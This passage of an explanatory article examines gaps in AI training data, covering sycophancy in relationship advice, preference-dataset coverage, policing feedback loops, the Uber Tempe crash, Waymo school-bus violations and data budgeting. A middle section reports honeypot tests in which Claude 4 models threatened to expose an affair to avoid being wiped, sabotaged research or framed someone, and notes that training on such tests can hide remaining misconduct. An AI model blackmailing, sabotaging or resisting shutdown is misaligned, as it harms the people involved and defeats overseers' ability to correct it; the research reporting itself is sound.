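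The researchers found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and that sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The extra pushback can't explain much of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If pushback occurs in an extra 6% of conversations, and each of those is nine percentage points more likely to include sycophancy, the rate rises by only about half a point. The rate for relationships was 16 points above the average, so something else about these conversations must matter more, such as Claude hearing only one person's account.

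Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people had pushed back. During training, Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. When giving relationship guidance, the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas of guidance. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to this data because many other things changed between the models.

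The test of the new models still depended partly on user feedback. It used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, but only those that people had shared by pressing a feedback button, so it left out users who never press it. Users who liked the flattery may have pressed thumbs up. The classifier was also a Claude model, so it may miss kinds of sycophancy that Claude models fail to detect.

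### Scores for answers that nobody rated

A reward model produces a score for any input, including one in a language or domain that none of the raters saw.

Preference datasets cover languages and tasks very unevenly. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that all but one of the open datasets it examined are 96–99% English. The exception is about 12% non-English, mainly French and German. In the dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, information seeking and coding make up more than 70% of the examples, while data analysis makes up 0.44%. More than 95% of the examples are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese, leaving at most 2.5% for all other languages.

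Preference datasets also differ in subject matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares the kinds of claims that users make in three of them. The claims in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are mostly factual, while Community Alignment has relatively more claims about morality, relationships and how people see themselves. A reward model trained only on HH-RLHF would have less training data relevant to scoring the relationship advice that Anthropic studied.

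These counts show where a reward model has little evidence, but not that its scores there are wrong. Kutasov and colleagues found more direct evidence of errors, in a preference model that misjudged scenarios with tools. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out responses that could harm a user's independence, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing by its scores did not change the share of harmful responses much.

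Missing data could explain this result, but so could raters who saw such responses and liked them. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would need to check whether the preference data contained such conversations and, if so, which responses the raters chose. The prompts were also artificial, and the language model that labelled the responses was inconsistent, which could have hidden a real effect.

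### How records reinforce themselves

A developer who uses past feedback to decide what to collect next can make an uneven record more uneven. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such a loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crimes only where they patrol, and the software learns from what they find.

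The simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the officer goes to the area that matches the colour of a randomly drawn ball, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with nine red balls and one black, area A will receive 90% of the patrols on average in the long run. Any single run settles on a share determined by the starting records and early luck. The officer never learns that the areas are equal, because each area's record grows in proportion to the visits it gets.

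If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, it gains about 11 black balls for every 10 red ones at first. The officer then goes to B a little more often, which adds black balls even faster. This continues until all the patrols go to B.

Ensign and colleagues ran the model with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven, although estimates of drug use suggested rates of 3.69 and 2.36 crimes a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would go to the first area 61% of the time, but the simulation sent them there all the time.

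Residents' crime reports reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Of Oakland's two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should get 57% of patrols. By the paper's formula, it gets 60% if residents' reports carry half the weight in the records, but 78% if they carry a tenth. This assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

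One proposed correction is to discard records from an area in proportion to how often officers go there. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the software drops 90% of the crime records from A and 10% of those from B. Areas with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares.

The same loop can develop in an AI system if the developer collects training data on topics that already have plenty of ratings or requests. The model improves on those topics, people use it for them more, and the next round of records again contains more of them. Unlike an officer in A, who can't see what happens in B, a developer can read unrated conversations on any topic. But the correction works only if the neglected topic has some records to give extra weight to. If people never ask about it, the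 developer has to find people who would.

### What written feedback can add

Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from the feedback they receive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* concluded that user feedback was too noisy to be reliable for training. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was useful and that the automated judges in such studies had missed the improvements.

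Researchers took good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. One kind of error removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers, with or without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 cases from real conversations, using what the users had written. The table shows the share of faults that each model fixed.

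| Faults and model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

(For planted errors and the smaller model, the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its tables, 42.7% and 77.9%.)

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next selected the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. In real conversations, it chose the corrected one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, with ties counting as failures. They found that revisions without feedback changed the style more, and they think Gemini gave style too much weight.

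A further test supports the worry that judges share the weaknesses of the models they judge. When Gemini 3 Flash chose between the smaller model's two versions, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix by itself and 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. User comments can therefore contain information that a developer wouldn't get by asking another model, which makes them especially valuable in a domain that both models know poorly.

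The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks in the table. Another model judged whether each revision addressed the user's comment, which favours revisions written with the comment in view, even if the user was mistaken. Its judgments agreed well with human checks on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The researchers also removed more than half of the real comments because they expressed personal wishes or wouldn't apply to other users. They didn't train any model on the feedback, so its value for training remains a prediction.

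A rating button also conveys much less than a written comment. Feedback that only marked the answer wrong, as a thumbs-down does, helped the larger model fix 3.4 percentage points more of the planted errors than it fixed with no feedback. Comments that explained the solution raised that gain to 9.3 points. Every real comment in the study came from someone who had asked the question, noticed a problem and written back.

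## Gaps that accidents revealed

Some failures become known without a user report, because they hurt someone or because a camera records them. Investigators can then ask for material that developers normally keep private, such as sensor logs and design details, and work out what the system did second by second. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Street lamps lit the road, but there was no crosswalk. Software was driving the car. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates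 transport accidents, gave the details in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path. The prediction depended on the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and on the usual goal of objects with that label. For example, the software would predict that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

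Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history. Measuring speed requires at least two positions, so a newly relabelled object could look stationary even if it had been moving.

The table gives the labels and predictions for the woman, who was walking across the road the whole time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
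| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

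For four seconds, the software predicted only that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Even when it kept one label long enough to build up a history, its prediction was wrong, because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added for fear that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

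The late recognition mattered more than the weak braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and needed roughly 140 feet to stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 75 feet away and needed 130. The system reported no faults during the trip, just as a language model can give a fluent wrong answer with no sign of an error.

### A design omission or missing data?

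The NTSB investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's final report is slightly less critical of Uber. The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross. This worked only as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never gave the woman that label.

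These were choices about how the software should treat its own labels. More training data wouldn't have made it assign goals to pedestrians outside crosswalks, or stopped it from discarding their earlier positions.

The classifier may also have produced unstable labels because its training data included few people pushing bicycles across dark roads. Poor sensor readings, or the way the software combined data from its three kinds of sensor, could also have caused them. The *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't describe the classifier's training data, and the final report makes no findings about it. The investigation therefore establishes a gap in the design, but not a coverage gap.

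The two problems may have made each other worse. The software might have predicted the woman's path despite the missing goal if the classifier had reliably recognised her as a pedestrian. It would also have had a better chance of doing so despite the wrong labels if it had kept her tracking history.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, rather than either of these. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and mentioned the software's trouble with the midblock crossing further down, as a limitation whose risks Uber should have managed. This makes sense for an agency trying to prevent crashes, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But anyone looking for coverage gaps or design omissions would miss this case if they read only the probable causes in accident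 reports.

### Why the test miles gave no warning

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary car. Uber cars hit something in only two incidents. One hit a bent post in a cycle lane, and the other hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Someone studying these incidents would have learned a lot about rear-end collisions but nothing about how the cars handled people crossing the road.

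Miles driven are a poor measure of how thoroughly a system has been tested in a particular situation, because most miles don't include that situation. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and meets someone crossing away from a crosswalk once every 100,000 miles, or ten times in all. A system that fails in a quarter of such encounters would still get through all ten about 6% of the time. Good human operators also hide failures, because they brake before the software's mistakes have any consequences.

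The road's history would have been just as reassuring, since the stretch where the woman died had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. Yet people did walk there. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. Four signs told people not to cross, so the city evidently expected some to try.

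Uber's restrictions on where its cars could drive themselves covered speed, type of road, weather and road surface, but not the behaviour of pedestrians. Uber could have found this omission before the crash if it had listed the right attributes, as in combinatorial coverage.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a 25 mph limit, it had made several changes:

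- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake even if that could only make a crash less severe.
- The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car stayed on. Uber had previously switched it off whenever its own software was driving.
- A second operator rode in the car, and Uber monitored the operators' attention in real time.

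Uber also fed the sensor data from the crash into a newer version of its software. This version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed many things at once. Keeping the tracking history wouldn't obviously correct the label, so the way the software recognised objects had probably changed too. The NTSB investigators mention a new way of combining sensor information, but no new training data.

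### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began investigating Waymo's self-driving cars in October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side while students were getting off. The agency had only this one report, but it considered earlier incidents very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

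By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to document 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo from NHTSA's Topka (2025). In one of them, the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

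This evidence came from people who weren't riding in the taxis. A passenger might not notice the bus, and an empty car has no passenger to complain, so a developer who relied on riders' ratings could easily have missed the problem. But Waymo was also warned by the tickets it received. Pickford, an Austin school district official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company had paid every ticket on time and so must have known about the violations.

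Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice for 3,067 vehicles, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The software included features to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could calculate that a car yielding to a school bus was in the way, and move it to clear the road. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every car so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which the notice doesn't describe.

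By this account, the car had already recognised the bus and was yielding to it, and the problem came from an interaction between two parts of the software rather than a data gap. The new prediction method could have been trained on too few stopped school buses, but Waymo's notice doesn't describe how the company built it.

Waymo's explanation may not cover every violation, either. The company dates the first known case to 22 September, but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district had videos going back to the first week of classes in August. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May. Any violations before the August release must have had another cause.

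### Violations after the update

The Austin district reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). These are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The violations in 2026 are much stronger evidence.

The NTSB describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

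In bus camera footage, this failure looks the same as the earlier ones, but it happened differently. It was closer to a known unknown, since the car asked for help and a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo might have the car ask because its software had too little data on school buses to decide confidently, or as a precaution. The reason is unclear from the NTSB's preliminary account.

Waymo did collect data for this problem. In December 2025, it brought two cars to Austin and ran tests with seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later said it was working with the district to "collect data on different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to a copy of a Verge article.

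This suggests Waymo thought its software might have trouble recognising some buses' lights, which would be a coverage gap. But it could also have wanted the recordings to test software it had already trained. Neither account shows whether Waymo trained on the data or whether the cars improved as a result. Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

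In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The update didn't end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were ten incidents a month for the two months before the update and three a month for the seven school months after it, 21 of the 41 would have come after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing hides the total.

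*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is a good sign, given how many it received the previous autumn. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

### Rates, selection and hindsight

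Peña has said that Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers are. The public incident counts can't confirm or refute this because they don't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered. By January 2026, the Austin district had counted about two dozen violations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars had encountered 2,400 stopped buses, but 0.01% if they had encountered 240,000. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to state how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall notice, filed a week later, lists 12 citations but not the number of encounters.

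Human drivers aren't a very high standard here, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Pickford objected that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is slightly unfair, since a fleet running the same software is more like one driver in many places than like many drivers. But the difference is real, because a ticket doesn't change how the cars drive until Waymo changes the software, and then every car changes at once.

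The cases investigators examine are also unusual. The NTSB studied the Tempe software because someone died, and its reports don't give a failure rate for the other people who crossed in front of Uber's cars. Austin's buses had cameras, but a district without them could have had the same problem and reported nothing.

Before the Tempe crash, the missing category was one of a great many situations that engineers might have thought to check, though it looks obvious in hindsight. Wendy Ju, who studies human–robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge something similar about Waymo, that it is hard to know what to design for without some understanding of everything that might happen. But thinking of a category isn't enough to ensure that the system handles it correctly. In 2018, Uber's operators could already tag unusual events on a tablet, and NTSB investigators gave a stopped school bus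 as an example of such an event. Waymo's software had features specifically for school buses, and one of them contributed to the violations.

An explanation of each violation would be the most useful evidence about missing data. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version involved, any contact with remote assistants, and the reason the car acted as it did. With those answers, investigators could separate cases where a car failed to recognise a bus's signals from cases where it recognised them and drove on anyway. Only failures of recognition would justify collecting more pictures of school buses.

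## Experiments that add data and measure the effect

Waymo recorded stopped school buses in Austin, but no public account shows whether the recordings changed how its cars drove. A developer can test whether extra data changes behavior by training two models the same way, giving the extra data to only one, and comparing how they behave. Kutasov and colleagues ran many such experiments to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests of agents.

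### Three explanations for the misconduct

Each test, called a honeypot, makes a model an agent in a fictional company and gives it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model reads emails about a plan to wipe it and learns that the person carrying it out is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. Two other honeypots test whether a model will sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

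The researchers considered three explanations:

1. Safety training had rewarded such behaviour by accident.
2. Another part of training, aimed at making the models more capable, had caused it as a side effect.
3. Safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on habits from pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. Safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chat. But pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. A model that hasn't learned how to behave as an agent may treat a honeypot as the opening of such a story and continue it the way those stories usually go.

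Some evidence for this fallback comes from changing the AI's name. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than when the scenario called it Claude. This would make sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude without changing what the model expects of other AIs. But the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

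In a more direct test, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the habits themselves. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chats. The stories weren't written to match the honeypots, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. A larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for the model) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

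These results show that text resembling pretraining data can change what an agent does, but not that science fiction caused the original problem, because good examples might help whatever the cause. Testing whether it did would mean removing the stories from the pretraining data and retraining the model, which is very expensive.

The case against the first two explanations is weaker. The researchers gave further reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the constitution. Conduct kept improving, even in the version that hadn't. If reinforcement learning had been rewarding misconduct, conduct should have got worse. However, the researchers used only the parts of reinforcement learning that target harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects from training in other skills.

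### Good conduct and good reasons

The obvious remedy was to train the model on honeypots like those used to test it. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new ones with the same structure, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on this and other datasets, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot.

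| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, with good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt reduced misconduct by only a third, even though it closed the gap in the number of examples. The 10,000 transcripts it added to a domain with hardly any data were all closely related to the test and showed the right behaviour.

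To get better responses, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). It told the model to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the trained model saw only the responses. The model refused the unethical option in both sets, but was more likely to explain why in the second set. In one example, it reasoned that changing performance data would be falsification and decided to object through proper channels instead. Cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the difference didn't come from the number of examples.

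Choosing transcripts with the preference model, which rated such scenarios inaccurately, worked even worse than the filter that had left misconduct at 15%. A developer therefore can't safely rely on an existing reward model to pick data for a new domain, because the model may give higher scores to the behaviour that the data should correct.

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One example concerns a security engineer at a power company who wants automated defences to act without human approval more often, because attacks are outpacing the staff. Claude declines to name a new limit, asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of such conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of honeypots, a set 28 times larger. (The write-up's introduction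 says that the advice brought misconduct down to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.)

Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to match the constitution more closely, so the factor of 28 doesn't measure the benefit of advice alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe this step for the honeypots. Without the rewriting, advice left misconduct at 19%, barely below the starting point. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised misconduct only to 2%, which could be chance. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the advice.

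### Tools that the model never needed

Another experiment came closer to filling the original gap. The existing reinforcement learning for safety mostly used harmful requests with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were useless for the task, and a human user was always present, so these were still chats.

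Mixing the altered chats with the originals made behavior on the honeypots improve faster during training. According to the detailed results, the effect was small but significant, although the introduction calls it substantial. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible.

Useless tools might help for a plausible theoretical reason. If no training example includes tools, "behave well" and "behave well when there are no tools" fit the data equally well, just as colour and whiskers both separated the dogs from the cats. Adding a few examples with tools is enough to make one rule fit the data better than the other.

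In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that chat training in general is unlikely to make agents safe. An agent runs inside a scaffold, software that connects the model to tools, memory and incoming information. Compared with a chatbot, it therefore receives longer and messier inputs, has more possible actions, works over many steps, and plans differently. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In another experiment they cite, standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

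The advice experiment is a counterexample to the strongest form of this argument, since training on chats alone nearly eliminated misconduct in the honeypots. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows how much chat and agents generally differ. Their practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that customers can put a model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, so adding one type of agent to the training data may leave gaps for others.

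### Why training on the test can hide a gap

A test with a few scenarios is useful only if behaviour in them resembles behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 100 equally common kinds of situation, and a test covers three of them. Before retraining, the test correctly measures 20%. If training fixes only those three, the test result drops to 0%, but the rate across all 100 is still 19.4%.

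Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honeypots.

The experiments on Sonnet 4 are cleaner. Kutasov and colleagues tested the retrained models on a broader automated assessment that covered many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of those trained on either the small or the large set of honeypots. This is good evidence that the advice taught something more general, which the researchers could see only because they had a second set of tests.

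A test that stays out of the training data can still gradually lose its value if it is used to choose that data. The researchers tried many datasets and preferred those that led to good results on the honeypots. With enough attempts, some would do so partly by luck or because they suited those particular scenarios. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a separate test that plays no part in choosing the data.

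All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, with its own tests. Most of the experiments used the two smaller of its three model sizes. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it changed other parts of training at the same time. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots, yet in the agent simulations of summer 2026 it interfered with work it objected to.

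The experiments are still better evidence of a gap in safety training than the earlier methods could provide, because changing the data changed the behaviour. They show less clearly what the gap was. Training on chats without tools closed most of it, but training on 10,000 examples in almost the same form as the test did not. Claude 4 may therefore have lacked reasons for behaving well under pressure, more than experience with tools.

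### When skill carries over but safety doesn't

A developer who adds safety data for some tasks hopes that the model will also behave safely on others. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training some agents to imitate a teacher that only did the tasks, and others to imitate a teacher that also followed safety requirements.

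In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher kept out of banned areas, and another prepared for the worst possible outside pushes. In a second experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, worked with customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table shows how far each student's actions were from its teacher's, using a different scale for each experiment.

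| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids banned areas | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

With customer records, the two students did about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by 7% for the unsafe teacher's student and by 57% for the safe teacher's student.

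Slutzky and colleagues think safety is harder to generalise because the safe way to do a task changes more from one task to the next. Two targets for a quadcopter may be close together, but if a banned area lies in front of one, the safe routes can be completely different. They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, the most the right behaviour can change for each unit of change in the task. Learning theory connects a high constant with poor generalisation.

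They prove a result for simple systems in which the next state is A × (current state) + B × (action) + a disturbance. Let L_safe be the constant for a controller that prepares for the worst disturbance, and L_unsafe the constant for one that doesn't. Under certain conditions,

L_safe ≥ c × L_unsafe

If the state is a single number, and both B and the cost of acting are 1, then c = 1/(6A) for positive A. With A = 0.01, the safe constant is at least about 17 times as large. With A = 0.2, c is 0.83, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. But in simulations with randomly chosen systems, the safe constant was consistently larger, even where the proof didn't guarantee it.

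The experiments measure how much a student differs from its teacher, not how much harm it causes. A student could differ from a safe teacher in harmless ways, or make one small mistake that matters. Slutzky and colleagues also studied only imitation, where students learn from what the teacher does. The nearest equivalent among the Claude experiments is the first set of honeypots, where copying good conduct helped only a little. Explaining the rules might have helped these students too. For an auditor, the results mean that a model's competence at a new task isn't evidence that its safety training covers that task.

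### Gaps of known size in a small model

If a program generates all of a model's training data, researchers can know exactly what the data lacked. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 59.5 million parameters to carry out programs one step at a time in MicroPy, a simple programming language they designed. They describe two failures in versions of the model that were trained without programs of certain shapes.

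In one version, every procedure in the training programs took at least one input. The researchers tested the model on a program that used a procedure with no inputs. The model made seven mistakes over 3,544 lines of execution, all around the calls to that procedure. The program as a whole failed, even though more than 99.7% of the lines were correct.

The other failure occurred in a step where the model had to copy a list of 52 entries, longer than any such list in its training. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, wrote the name of the wrong object, then copied the remaining 200 or so tokens correctly. The output was still a well-formed list. The right name wasn't among the model's ten most likely choices, although it appeared in the text to be copied.

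After the researchers added both shapes to the training programs, the retrained model made no mistakes on the calls without inputs and chose the right name from the long list. This is what we would expect if the missing shapes had caused the failures. But these are single examples from one model, chosen to illustrate gaps the designers had foreseen.

Xu and colleagues describe the model as falling back on its "prior", meaning the patterns it had learned from familiar programs. This explanation resembles the one for Claude 4, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the second failure, the model may simply have lost its place in a long list. In both cases, the output kept a familiar form, so nothing in its appearance revealed the mistake.

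### Dividing a collection budget

Once an experiment shows that new data helps, a developer whose training data has several gaps has to decide how much to collect for each. Learning curves can answer this, but choosing the fewest rows that fill every gap doesn't.

A common form of curve is a power law. Suppose a slice with n examples has

loss = 2 × n^(−0.3)

Adding 900 examples to a slice of 100 lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.25. Adding 900 to a slice of 10,000 lowers it only from 0.126 to 0.123. The effect also depends on how steeply loss falls as data is added. If another slice of 100 follows the flatter curve n^(−0.05), its loss starts higher, at 0.79, but 900 more examples lower it only to 0.71.

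Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, turned this into a method for deciding what to buy:

1. Train the model on random samples of different sizes, and measure its loss on each slice.
2. Fit a curve of the form b × n^(−a) to each slice.
3. Choose the number of new examples for each slice that makes the total of the predicted losses as small as possible within the budget. The calculation can include a different price for each slice and an extra penalty for slices with above-average loss.
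4. Buy some of the data, fit the curves again, and repeat until the money runs out.

Step 4 is there because adding data to one slice can change the model's loss on others, and curves fitted at the start would not reflect those changes. When the researchers added photographs of white men to a set of faces, the loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women, whose pictures were similar.

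The method did better than adding the same number of examples to every slice, though its main advantage was more even loss across slices. On pictures of ten types of clothing, with 3,000 examples to add, an equal split lowered the average loss from 0.472 to 0.355, while using the curves to divide the examples lowered it to 0.341. The average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss fell from 0.283 to 0.230 with the equal split and to 0.173 with the curves.

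Adding up the losses treats every slice as equally important, however rare it is. In the first example, suppose the slice with 100 examples makes up 2% of use and the slice with 10,000 makes up the other 98%. Adding 900 examples to the small slice lowers the average loss in use by 0.0050, compared with 0.0032 for the large one. If the small slice is only 1% of use, the reduction from adding to it falls to 0.0025, so adding the examples to the large slice helps more. A developer who cares about serious mistakes in a rare domain therefore has to give that domain more weight than its share of use.

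### Starting from zero examples

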